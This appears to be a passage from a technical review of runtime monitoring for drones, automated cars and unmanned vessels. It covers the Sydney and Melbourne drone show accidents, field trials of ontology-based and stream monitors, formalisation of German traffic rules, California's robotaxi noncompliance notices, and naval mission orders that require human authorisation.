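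When interference disrupts satellite positioning, the supervisor may still receive reports and send commands, but the monitor can no longer reliably determine where the drone is. It should then give the verdict "not yet known" for every rule about zones and also report the loss of accuracy.

#### Sydney, May 2026

Both kinds of link may have contributed to a drone show accident at the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026. The show used up to 1,000 drones. According to DroneXL (2026), 83 fell into the harbour and six onto the boardwalk, but nobody was hurt. The operator, Skymagic, blamed a change in the radio environment after take-off that made the drones' positions less accurate. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2026) lists the accident under "Datalink" and expected to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026.

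Skymagic's account, quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, suggests that the command link still worked at least partly. The loss of accuracy made some drones start landing automatically. The pilots then stopped the rest of the fleet in the air, assessed the situation and ordered the unaffected drones home. Some of the landing drones reached the geofence and switched themselves off, according to Zakon.kz's *Десятки дронов рухнули на глазах у зрителей во время шоу в Сиднее* (2026).

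A report to a human could hardly have saved the drones that landed automatically, because their software responded before anyone could have read a report. A report could still help with the others, which the pilots did bring back. If accuracy declined gradually, a trigger like the one that counts satellites might have prompted the pilots to recall the fleet before the first landings. If accuracy collapsed within a second or two, even a perfect monitor would have warned them too late.

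The more important decision came before the flight, when somebody chose what a drone should do without a reliable position estimate. Landing on the spot over a harbour usually destroys the drone but may be the safest choice for spectators, though it is less safe near the water's edge. Skymagic said no drone left the show's safety boundary, but a witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* said one fell within metres of people. A rule checked before take-off could have flagged places where an automatic landing might end on the boardwalk. In an article republished by ScienceAlert, the roboticists Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue that an emergency landing should be planned for throughout a flight.

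#### Melbourne, July 2023

A warning would probably have made more difference at an earlier show in Melbourne, where 427 of 500 drones ended up in the water. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* attributes the accident to wind above the drones' limit of 8 m/s. The ground station displayed the wind speed but gave no alert when it exceeded the limit, and the pilot didn't know the display existed.

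About 15 seconds after the first drones took off, the screen showed errors for 45 of them, mostly because they were out of position. Half a minute later, the fleet began to move out over the harbour. The pilot first tried to stop it about a minute after the errors appeared, but hadn't selected any drones, so the command had no effect. A second attempt five seconds later reached all the drones that were still connected. Within about another minute, the ground station had lost connection to almost 400 drones.

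The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed the wind speed. A rule that compared the wind speed with 8 m/s could have alerted them while the drones were still above the launch site. Half a minute's warning would have been enough for the response times NASA measured, but not for the minute the pilot took when faced with dozens of separate errors. Bringing the whole fleet back at once would still have been risky, because the drones had no sensors for avoiding each other.

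## Trials on drones

Sieber and colleagues tested their monitor on two missions, one simulated and one with a real drone. In each, the drone had to observe traffic at five places, in any order, while a supervisor received the monitor's reports.

Both missions used the same software, built largely from standard parts. An open-source autopilot called PX4 controlled the rotors. ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, passed messages between the other programs, including the monitor and the mission software. These programs ran in containers, which are packages that include everything a program needs to run the same way on any computer. In the simulation, a physics simulator called Gazebo replaced the drone's body and surroundings and supplied the sensor data. On a real drone, the autopilot runs on its own controller and the containers run unchanged on a second small computer, so the real flight could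 test the same monitor as the simulation.

### The simulated flight over Hamburg

The simulated drone was a class C5 quadcopter. It observed traffic from 80 metres and flew between locations at 120 metres. One rule required it to stay at least 100 metres above residential areas, but on some stretches it had not yet climbed that high when it reached the houses. The monitor reported a danger, the supervisor decided to ignore it, and the drone completed its mission.

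The monitor had checked this mission before take-off and found no hazard, presumably because the drone could have flown lawfully by climbing straight up before crossing any houses. The pre-flight check can't predict that a drone will take an unlawful route when a lawful one exists, which is a good reason to keep checking during the flight.

### The real flight

The real drone was a commercial hexacopter of class C3, which flew over a small test field without roads. The researchers cut the flight heights to a tenth, so the drone observed from 8 metres and travelled at a height of 12 metres. They also made the zones smaller and lowered the maximum speed. The check before take-off showed that the drone couldn't legally reach its fourth goal, so they removed that goal.

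At 10 a.m., on the way from the third goal to the second, the drone flew into a triangular zone that represented an outdoor pool. The monitor reported this, and the drone flew further into the zone while the supervisor was deciding how to respond. The supervisor then ordered an immediate landing, and the mission failed because the drone landed inside the zone. At a real pool, the same order might have landed the drone among swimmers.

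A scaled-down flight understates some problems, such as braking. If the researchers also cut the speed to a tenth (they don't give the factor), a braking distance of 37.5 metres would shrink with the square of the speed to 0.375 metres, a hundredth of the original, while the zones are only a tenth of the size. Positioning errors don't shrink, so an error of three metres on the test field matters as much as one of 30 metres over Hamburg. The supervisor's delay is more realistic, because a drone at a tenth of the speed takes as long to cross the small zone as it would to cross the large one at full speed.

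The drone flew at 12 metres, which was also the altitude limit on the test field. Real drones don't hold their height perfectly, so one would expect the altitude rule to produce a series of brief reports. Sieber and colleagues mention no such reports, but they describe only selected events.

### What the two missions did not measure

The researchers didn't measure how long the monitor took to detect the drone in the pool zone or how far the drone flew before it landed, and they didn't count false alarms. One person supervised one drone, so the missions provide no evidence about the workload of supervising several. The researchers didn't run another monitor on the same flights, though a short program that compared the drone's position with a triangle and the time with the pool's opening hours would also have caught the violation.

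An ontology should work better than a conventional program when rules change or when the same rules have to cover many kinds of drone. The researchers could have tested this by asking people to add a new regulation to both systems, then comparing the time taken and the mistakes made. The missions show that the parts work together and that the monitor can detect a violation the researchers had foreseen.

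Some reviewers raised similar doubts. One asked how anyone could be sure the method performed better than others, and doubted that it was reusable. Another asked for a comparison with the state of the art and for numerical results. Sieber and colleagues said that they weren't competing on speed, and argued that the method is reusable because it requires little knowledge of the individual drone. They also added a reference on ontology size and computing time, a fuller description of the software and a video of the simulation. The reviewer who had asked for numerical results then requested only a final check for typing errors.

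The reply about reuse is only partly convincing. The paper lists a general interface between drone and monitor as the most important thing still missing, because someone has to configure the monitor to find each drone's data. The group planned to work on this next and to extend the method to other vehicles and mixed teams of robots. The group doesn't appear to have published a trial of these extensions by late 2026.

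### The German Aerospace Center's monitors

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has worked for longer on monitors that don't use an ontology. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2018) describes about a year of work on DLR's ARTIS research drones, which weigh up to 85 kg. The researchers interviewed the engineers responsible for each component, then wrote the rules in Lola, the forerunner of RTLola.

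Most of these rules concern the drone's own parts. One detects jumps in the satellite position. From two successive positions, it calculates how far the drone seems to have moved, and compares this with how far it could have moved at its measured speed:

distance between positions − speed × time > 1 m

If the inequality holds, the monitor reports an invalid signal. This detects sudden jumps but not gradual drift. With 50 readings a second, a false position could move away from the true one at almost 50 metres a second without triggering the rule. Under other rules, the monitor reports when fuel falls below a half, a quarter and a tenth of its starting level, or when the mission software makes an invalid change of state.

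Adolf and colleagues' monitor needed little computing power. It could check logs of simulated flights of up to 15 minutes within seconds, using less than 1.5 MB of memory. They then ran it on a real flight computer connected to a simulated world, and the main components still produced data 50 times a second. When the monitor processed readings in batches of 100, the rate rose slightly, to between 50.1 and 50.3. The researchers don't report how many violations they found, but they say the monitor made debugging much more effective. The greater burden was writing the specifications, which they call "extremely difficult and expensive".

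One of their own rules shows how easy it is to make a mistake. It should report an error if the drone has been in its landing state for more than 20 seconds without reaching the ground. As printed, however, the rule sets the timer to zero whenever the drone is in the landing state, so the timer can never exceed 20 seconds during a landing, and a monitor using the rule would never report a failed one. The mistake may exist only in the printed version.

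Schirmer later found in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) that specifications based on interviews with aviation experts still contained errors, and extended Lola to catch some of them before a flight. A specification can include a statement that must always hold, for example that the monitor never triggers braking and a parachute at the same time. A program then tries to prove the statement from the rules and stated assumptions about the data. The same method could reveal the faulty landing rule if someone checked whether it could ever fire.

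#### Finding people at a landing site

Schirmer's thesis also reports real flights. In one, a hexacopter flew over mannequins at a mock landing site, and a neural network searched the camera images for people. The monitor accepted a detection only if a laser scanner had found an object in the same part of the image within the previous 200 milliseconds. The thesis shows two correct detections that the monitor confirmed and a false one that it rejected, but gives no error rates.

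The rates matter because the rule can also do harm. If the camera finds a person and the laser scanner misses them, the monitor marks a correct detection as false. Near a landing site, ignoring a real person is much worse than avoiding an imaginary one. The conversion between the two images works only within a certain range of altitudes, so the monitor needs another rule to check that the drone is within it.

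For this flight, the researchers used the program described in *A ROS Adapter for RTLola*, by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues. It addresses part of the interface problem by connecting each input of a specification to the ROS data stream with the matching name. PX4 alone offers more than 50 such streams. Sieber and colleagues also used PX4 and ROS 2, so a similar adapter could save them some manual work. However, the RTLola adapter matches streams by name, whereas DyKnow matches them by meaning.

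#### Ten waypoints and a strong wind

In another flight, the monitor checked whether a drone followed its planned route. The drone had to stay within 10 metres of the route and pass within 5 metres of each of ten waypoints in order, with 30 seconds to get from one to the next. It stayed close enough to the route until it turned for home, but reached one waypoint too late and, according to the monitor, never reached the last one.

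Schirmer's conclusion that the monitor worked as intended is fair, but the result for the last waypoint needs some interpretation. The drone ended its mission there and flew home, so the autopilot had evidently registered the waypoint as reached. The monitor and the autopilot probably used different distances to define "reached". A supervisor reading the monitor's report would need to know whether the drone had skipped part of its task or had only passed slightly too far from the waypoint.

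Schirmer also studied what happens after a monitor correctly detects a violation, using simulated cargo aircraft that shut down automatically when they crossed a geofence. Each aircraft had to land within a buffer beyond the fence. The buffer was 1,200 metres for a gyrocopter, which descends on its freely turning rotor, and 400 metres for two fixed-wing aircraft with parachutes. The simulations varied the height, the direction of approach and the wind, which reached 12.4 m/s. The fixed-wing aircraft always landed inside their buffer, but the gyrocopter sometimes drifted out of its larger one in strong wind, even though the monitor had triggered the shutdown. A better monitor would not have prevented this, so the remedy is a larger buffer or a ban on flying in such wind.

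*A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, sorts rules into five levels, from lowest to highest: individual sensors, systems, the aircraft, the mission and the whole operation. The satellite rule belongs near the bottom, and geofences and most legal limits belong at the top. Ontologies seem most useful at the top, where permission depends on the kind of drone, the place and the time of day. Rules at the lower levels mostly compare numbers, so an ontology would add little there.

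### Two American projects

Dutle and colleagues designed NASA's chain of tools, which starts with FRET and turns written requirements into monitors, for ICAROUS, software that flies drones beyond their operator's sight. ICAROUS detects imminent conflicts, such as with a geofence or another aircraft ahead, and calculates a way out. It ignores the mission's commands until it has resolved the conflict. The monitor would alert the operator if the drone still came too close to the geofence or aircraft.

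A program could generate some of the rules directly from the drone's settings. For example, it could turn the maximum altitude an operator enters into a requirement that the drone never fly higher. This saves work and keeps the rule consistent with the setting, but the monitor then can't detect a wrong setting, such as an altitude of 1,200 instead of 120.

The project was still unfinished in 2020, and Dutle and colleagues reported no flights, violations or measurements of runtime overhead. But they had systematically tested FRET's translation into logic on short sequences of values, and were working to prove that it is always correct.

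*Monitoring CPS at Runtime*, by Vierhauser, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, reports the runtime overhead of monitoring. In 2018 they adapted ReMinds, a monitor for the software of metal plants, to Dronology, a University of Notre Dame system that controls several drones at once. When a new drone registers, ReMinds automatically applies the existing drone rules to it, which provides one benefit of class knowledge without an ontology.

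The researchers wrote ten rules. Five concern values that each drone reports: its flight mode, speed, altitude, battery level and number of satellites. One requires drones to stay more than 10 metres apart, and four concern Dronology's internal messages, such as a command that must follow take-off within five seconds. They then simulated 10, 20 and 30 drones on random routes for five hours each:

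| Drones | Pairs of drones | Separation checks | All checks | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1.5 million | 2.4 million | 133 |
| 20 | 190 | 6.4 million | 8.2 million | 457 |
| 30 | 435 | 13.6 million | 16.3 million | 907 |

The separation rule accounts for most of the checks because it applies to every pair of drones. Tripling the number of drones creates almost ten times as many pairs, and the number of separation checks rose about ninefold. The median time per check ranged from 0.11 to about 14 milliseconds, depending on the rule and the number of drones, and the monitor used at most 930 MB of memory on a desktop computer.

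These times are short enough for immediate warnings, but they leave less room for additional drones than it might appear. With 30 drones, the median separation check took 0.69 milliseconds. If the checks ran one after another, they would keep a processor busy roughly 63 per cent of the time, and with 40 drones the processor would fall behind. These estimates are rough because medians can differ from averages and the checks may run in parallel. A program could also reduce the load by skipping pairs of drones that are kilometres apart.

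Vierhauser and colleagues don't report how many violations the monitor found, or whether it found the right ones, so the experiment measures speed but not accuracy. The paper also gives two limits for the battery, 10 per cent in the list of rules and 15 per cent in the sample code. The sample may have been only an illustration, but a supervisor who read the list would expect the alarm at a different battery level from the one in the code.

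### Simulation and test flights

Simulation is the only practical way to produce large numbers of violations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one violation in a hundred, a developer must test it on about 300 violations without a miss, because the probability that a monitor with a 1 per cent miss rate catches every violation falls below 5 per cent only at 299 violations (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). A computer can simulate that many violations overnight and vary the wind and the approach each time. In the field test by Sieber and colleagues, one violation occurred during the flight, and a monitor that misses half of all violations would have had an even chance of catching it.

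A simulated drone has only the faults its programmers gave it. When DLR researchers pushed an aircraft around a yard, for example, walls caused false position readings that a simulation with perfect satellite reception would not reproduce. Vierhauser and colleagues argue from their experience with simulated and real drones that their simulator closely resembles real flight. Schirmer is more cautious, and warns that people have to check the results by hand and that every part of the simulation has to match the real aircraft.

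Real flights are better at revealing such surprises. The disagreement about the last waypoint emerged in a single flight, as did the supervisor's landing order that left the drone inside the pool zone. But researchers choose the place, the weather and the route, and the supervisor knows a test is under way. A supervisor who expects a violation within ten minutes will probably respond faster than one who has seen none for a month.

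### Everyday use in Dubai

Dubai already monitors everyday flights for breaches of their approved terms. In October 2026, Gulf News described the Dubai Civil Aviation Monitoring System, which the emirate's aviation authority began developing in 2023 and first tested in mid-2025. It now runs around the clock and covers the airspace from the ground up to where commercial flights begin. Besides drones, it monitors balloons, fireworks, lasers and cranes.

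Operators apply for permission in advance, and the approved schedule and plan go into the system. If a flight breaches the terms, the system immediately alerts the operator and the authority. The system leaves penalties to the authority, which reviews each alert and issues a violation only if the operator broke the rules. A malfunction, such as one linked to the weather or air pressure, doesn't count as a violation. The authority can also suspend an operator's permit until the operator has corrected the problem. If someone flies without any approval, the system notifies the police, who send a patrol to check the pilot and the drone.

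This arrangement avoids two of the difficulties that Sieber and colleagues face. The authority grants the approvals itself, so it should have a complete list of them. The reviewer also has time, because a decision about a penalty can wait until after the flight. Stopping a dangerous flight is still urgent, and the system depends on the operator, a duty officer or the police to do it.

Little is publicly known about the system's methods. Most of the description comes from Saeed Belhoul, who heads the authority's IT department and has an interest in presenting the system well. He doesn't explain how it locates drones, which is hardest when they fly without approval, since they may not broadcast their position. It is also unclear how the authority writes its rules and whether it uses an ontology. Gulf News calls the system AI-powered, but comparing a flight with its approved time and area doesn't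 require machine learning. ANRA Technologies (2025) announced a contract for a drone traffic platform in Dubai that will also authorise flights and monitor the airspace, but the connection between the two systems is unclear.

Everyday use can show what share of alerts are false under normal conditions, which simulations and a few test flights cannot. The authority could calculate this share from its reviews, but Gulf News reports neither the share nor the number of alerts. Neither figure would cover violations that trigger no alert. To estimate how many violations the system misses, the authority could have drones break the rules on purpose, without telling the duty officers when, and count how many of these violations the system reports.

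## Trials on road vehicles and vessels

Unlike a drone's height limit, many traffic rules depend on other people. A safe following distance depends on how hard the car in front might brake, and whether a car has to stop at a pedestrian crossing depends on whether someone on the pavement intends to cross. A monitor can get positions and speeds from sensors, but it has to infer or assume intentions.

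People also want different things from the same car. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated car approaching a crossing. Its passengers may want it to stop only if a collision is imminent, but pedestrians expect it to slow down early. Someone has to choose between these expectations before anyone can write a rule.

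### From "safe distance" to a formula

Section 4 of the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO) requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front that they can stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. To turn this into a formula, suppose that the front car is travelling at speed v₁ and slows at a rate a₁. The rear car is travelling at v₂, starts to brake after a reaction time t, and slows at a₂. The front car covers v₁²/(2a₁) before it stops, and the rear car covers v₂·t + v₂²/(2a₂). The gap must be larger than the difference:

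d = v₂·t + v₂²/(2a₂) − v₁²/(2a₁)

(This compares only the places where the cars stop. If the rear car is much faster but has much better brakes, the two could collide on the way, so a complete formula also has to cover that case.)

The statute gives no numbers for the safe distance or for the values used to calculate it. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and both slow at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 30 metres with a reaction time of one second and 60 metres with a reaction time of two seconds. If the reaction time is one second but the front car can slow at 10 m/s², the distance is about 41 metres.

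A monitor also has to know when the rule applies. If another car squeezes in ahead, the gap is suddenly too small, but the driver behind has done nothing wrong. In temporal logic, the rule could be:

```
always ((follows(x, y) ∧ ¬once[0,3] cutsIn(y, x))
  → gap(x, y) > d)
```

Here "once[0,3]" means "at some moment in the last three seconds", so the driver has three seconds to restore the gap, a number that also isn't in the statute.

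Recordings of human drivers can help show whether such choices are sensible. At 108 km/h, a driver 40 metres behind another car complies if the formula assumes a reaction time of one second, but not if it assumes two. If most drivers in a recording violated a formula, the share of violations alone wouldn't show whether they were driving too close or the formula was stricter than the courts.

Rizaldi, Maierhofer and others have translated parts of the German regulation directly into logic. Salem and colleagues object that this hides the assumptions behind the formulas. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires developers to be able to trace a specification back to its sources. An IEEE standard lists a minimum set of assumptions about motion for use in safety models, but leaves further refinement to regulators and manufacturers. Salem and colleagues' objection is fair, but it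 concerns documentation more than logic. A developer could record the reason for each number beside the formula. Salem and colleagues themselves suggest combining their method with temporal logic.

### A pedestrian crossing in four rules

Their method, the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, is meant to make the assumptions explicit. The worked example is section 26 of the StVO, under which drivers must let pedestrians cross if they foreseeably intend to use a pedestrian crossing. Before formalising anything, Salem and colleagues go through the four steps of a German legal assessment:

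1. *Premise*: ask which duties section 26 gives the driver in this scene.
2. *Definition*: collect the conditions. Official guidance requires lines on the road (sign 293) to mark a crossing, and a blue sign (sign 350) also indicates one.
3. *Subsumption*: apply the conditions to the scene. Both signs are present and a pedestrian is nearby. Salem and colleagues assume that somebody near a crossing intends to use it.
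4. *Result*: the driver must approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary.

They then put the objects in the scene into a grid of twelve zones around the car and write the reasoning as SWRL rules. One rule establishes that a sign is in the zone ahead. Another concludes from both signs, and from the car being near them, that there is a valid crossing. A third contains the assumption about the pedestrian. Slightly rearranged, it is:

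```
ValidPedestrianCrossing(?f1) ^ fact_applies(?f1, true)
^ PedestrianNearPedestrianCrossing(?f2)
^ fact_applies(?f2, true)
^ PedestrianCrossingIntention(?f3)
-> fact_applies(?f3, true)
```

Under the last rule, the pedestrian's intention to cross means that the car should keep its lane and stop. Anyone who disagrees can trace that conclusion back through the rules to the assumption about the pedestrian, and from there to section 26.

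Salem and colleagues tried the rules on two scenes. In one, a pedestrian stands beside the crossing, and the reasoner correctly infers that the car must stop. In the other, the pedestrian steps into the road between the car and the crossing. This position is in a different zone, so the reasoner doesn't infer that anyone is near the crossing, and the specification lets the car continue at its desired speed and hit the pedestrian.

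The assessment in ordinary language had concluded that the car must stop in both scenes. The mistake came from translating "near" into zones. A check for contradictions couldn't find it, because the rules were consistent with each other.

The fix was to drop the condition about location, so that the presence of any pedestrian is enough to infer that they intend to cross. Salem and colleagues cite German court decisions that in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross outside the markings. But the car now stops for anyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, and a monitor based on the same rule would report a violation whenever a car drove past somebody waiting for a bus there. Salem and colleagues suggest adding the pedestrian's posture to the rule, which would require another detector and another assumption.

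The published rules would need more work before a monitor could use them. They don't connect the crossing intention to a particular pedestrian, so a report could show that someone wanted to cross, but not who. None of the four rules leads to the conclusion that the car may drive on, and SWRL provides no way to infer this from the absence of a pedestrian. This matters less at the design stage, where developers describe the whole scene themselves. Salem and colleagues accept the open-world assumption for that reason, and leave it to people to check whether the specification is complete.

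Two scenes are too few to show that the method works for a whole traffic code, especially since people have to model each scene by hand. The example does show how a written assumption helps with repairs, though the second scene exposed the problem. Salem and colleagues also found that lawyers could discuss the rules more easily using a diagram, with arrows from the signs and the pedestrian to the stopping manoeuvre.

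Manufacturers have reason to keep such records because the European Union approves an automated vehicle only if it complies with local traffic rules, which differ between member states. The records could also matter in a product liability case. But Salem and colleagues don't claim that their method guarantees compliance, and they note that German legal scholarship doesn't generally accept the formalisation of law.

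### Recordings, designs and moving cars

Salem and colleagues use an ontology while developers are deciding what a car should do, whereas Westhofen and colleagues designed their temporal queries for use after a test drive. They argue that automated cars are too complex for design alone to guarantee correct behaviour, so manufacturers have to test them. A typical requirement consists of a situation and the behaviour it calls for. A program finds the situation in the recording of the drive, and the tester then checks whether the car behaved as required.

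A pedestrian's intentions are much easier to infer from a recording, because the program can use what the pedestrian did next. A monitor on a moving car has to infer them earlier. At 50 km/h, with a delay of one second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car needs about 26 metres to stop. If the monitor waits until the pedestrian steps into the road 20 metres ahead, it will identify the intention correctly but too late to prevent a collision.

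REDriver and AgentSpec check a car's behaviour as it drives, but their driving tests were in simulation. Salem and colleagues also point to RuleFuser, which combines written rules with machine learning to plan a car's path and can do better in situations unlike its training data. Its rules help choose the path, so it is closer to REDriver than to a monitor that only reports.

On public roads, people outside the car can also check its behaviour. California now has a formal procedure for reporting what they see.

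### Police notices in California

In 2025, police officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket. Traffic citations had to go to a licensed driver, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). The DMV holds the manufacturer responsible for correcting the behaviour because the manufacturer's hardware and software drive the car.

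Since 1 July 2026, an officer in California who sees an alleged traffic violation by a driverless car has been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can leave the notice in the car, hand it to a company representative at the scene or, if there was no traffic stop, send it to the company. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous. The DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that misses the deadline.

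The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Template* lists the fields in the resulting record. They include the date, time and GPS coordinates, the vehicle's model, number plate and identification number, and the manufacturer's name. Other fields cover anyone in the car, any company representative the officer dealt with, what happened to the car afterwards, and the officer's details. The officer describes the driving in words, and priority has a separate field.

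The records have no separate field for the rule that the car allegedly broke. To count illegal U-turns, somebody would have to read and classify the descriptions, and two officers may describe the same manoeuvre differently. Linking each notice to a rule in an ontology would make the records easier to compare. The coordinates have four decimal places, or about 11 metres from north to south, which is enough to identify a junction but not a lane.

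The record also contains no sensor data. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a separate recorder that stores sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision. That definition doesn't cover an illegal U-turn without a collision, so investigators may depend on the officer's account and whatever the company chose to store.

Before it adopted the rules, the California DMV proposed replacing the old reports of *disengagements* with the notices and other measures. In a disengagement, the automated system stops driving during a test and a person takes over. Notices measure compliance with the law more directly, but their number depends on where police officers are. Dividing that number by the miles driven, which manufacturers also have to report, would not correct for this.

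The notices could be useful for testing a monitor. A manufacturer can use the time and place on each notice to find the car's log. If the monitor reported nothing at that moment, it may have missed a violation, or the officer may have been mistaken. An alert without a notice is weaker evidence of a monitor error, because there may have been no officer there.

#### Zones that officials send to the cars

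Under the same regulations, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone and send it to manufacturers electronically. No driverless car may enter, and those already inside must leave. This avoids a problem that German drone operators have with accident sites, because officials supply the zone's location and no camera has to recognise it.

The wording of the deadline leaves room for two interpretations. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a duty to "direct their fleets to leave the identified areas within two minutes" of receiving the message. The two minutes could apply to the company's instruction or to the cars' departure:

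```
always (zoneOrder → eventually[0,120] instructionSent)
always (zoneOrder → eventually[0,120] ¬inZone)
```

A robotaxi stuck behind a fire engine could satisfy the first formula and violate the second. The full regulation may settle which formula applies, but a programmer working from the summary would have to choose between them. The monitor would also need another formula for the ban on entering.

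#### Waymo on the freeway

The California DMV can now impose limited restrictions on a company's fleet, such as on its size, speed or location. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Three robotaxis had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another reportedly failed to obey a police vehicle holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended its freeway service in other states. It is unclear whether police notices contributed to the DMV's decision.

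Detecting that a construction zone is closed can be much harder than writing a rule against entering it, since the evidence may be a row of cones that somebody put out an hour earlier. If the car's cameras miss the cones, a monitor that uses the same images will miss the violation too. A police officer or construction worker can provide an independent observation, but usually only after the car has entered.

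Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes a law, signed in September, that requires companies to report more and allows local penalties for blocking emergency operations. Most of the law takes effect in July 2028.

### Orders for a vessel out of contact

A vessel beyond radio range may have no supervisor who can give it orders, so researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California do much of the checking before departure. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) describe their *Mission Execution Ontology*, which represents a mission's goals, the constraints on them and the features the vehicle needs. The weapons manufacturer Raytheon, where Wu works, funded the project.

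The method is based on experience with two underwater vehicles. Phoenix, which the school tested at sea in the mid-1990s, used a general reasoning program in place of a submarine commander. The program worked, but the researchers concluded that they could not in general prove such a program correct for a given mission. For Phoenix's successor, Aries, they used a fixed set of mission phases with defined transitions, which let them check every possible outcome and show that the missions were correctly programmed.

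In the current version, each phase can end in *success*, *failure* or *exception*, and the orders specify what to do next in each case. An exception can occur when the vehicle has broken an ethical constraint or is about to. For example, the vehicle might go to a meeting point after a successful launch, try to fix the fault after a failed one, and wait for instructions after an exception.

A mission with eight phases has 24 such transitions. If each phase runs once, there are at most 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences of outcomes, which a computer can easily check. Loops make this harder, because a vehicle may search the same area repeatedly. The orders then also need stopping conditions, such as a deadline, a maximum number of attempts or a low battery. Brutzman and colleagues list such conditions but leave expressing them precisely in the ontology to future work.

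#### Before departure

An officer's staff first draw the mission as a diagram and write it in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured format based on naval terms. Software validates the format and converts the orders into OWL. A reasoner then checks for contradictions, and SPARQL queries check for missing prerequisites and constraints. Finally, the staff run the mission in a simulator. The commanding officer should approve the orders only after understanding them.

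A simple query for incomplete orders, with invented names, would be:

```
SELECT ?phase WHERE {
  ?phase a :MissionPhase .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?phase :nextOnException ?next }
}
```

It returns every phase that has no instructions for what to do after an exception. The closed-world assumption is reasonable here because the orders should be complete before the vessel leaves.

These checks are verification before the mission. They can find a missing instruction or a contradiction, but they don't observe the vessel.

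#### During the mission

At sea, the control software has to determine whether each phase has succeeded or failed and whether any constraint is at risk. This resembles runtime verification, except that the software also uses the result to select the next phase. The earlier check that the orders cover every outcome is of little help if the software mistakes one outcome for another. For example, if it wrongly registers the lifeboat as found, the vessel will start the next phase in the wrong place.

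Brutzman and colleagues designed four missions of increasing difficulty:

| Mission | Task | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Find the sailor near the ship and keep track of them until rescue | The crew can take over immediately or order the vehicle to keep clear |
| Lifeboat | Find a distant lifeboat, track it and relay messages | The commander sets default behaviour in case the link fails |
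| Pirate boats | Warn pirates chasing a merchant ship, and attack if necessary | The commander must confirm who the targets are and authorise lethal force |
| Hospital ship | Respond to what seem to be a warship's signals | A human must confirm the target and authorise lethal force |

In the last mission, an enemy has made a hospital ship give off a warship's electronic signals. Brutzman and colleagues compare two sets of orders for unmanned vehicles. Under the first, the vehicles react to the signals at once and attack the hospital ship, which is a war crime. Under the second, they must first identify the ship by comparing several kinds of evidence, and a human must authorise the attack. The authorisation doesn't come, so the vehicles raise an alert and search for the real enemy.

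The researchers also ran simulations to check whether the missions could be carried out and to find hidden flaws. In an interactive simulation, people and software together carried out an eight-phase version of the sailor mission. The researchers conclude that the four missions show that the method is logically sound and that people can understand the orders. The missions are reasonable evidence that the format can express such tasks, but much weaker evidence about behaviour at sea, because the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and knew where the deception was. The hospital ship comparison is also one-sided, since only one set of orders includes the constraint that prevents the attack.

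The method helps a commander spot an order that lacks such a constraint. But Brutzman and colleagues allow a human to authorise lethal force either during the mission or in advance. If the commander has to decide during the mission, a vessel without a link can't attack, and may be unable to protect the merchant ship. With advance authorisation, the vessel can act alone, but nobody can question its identification of the hospital ship.
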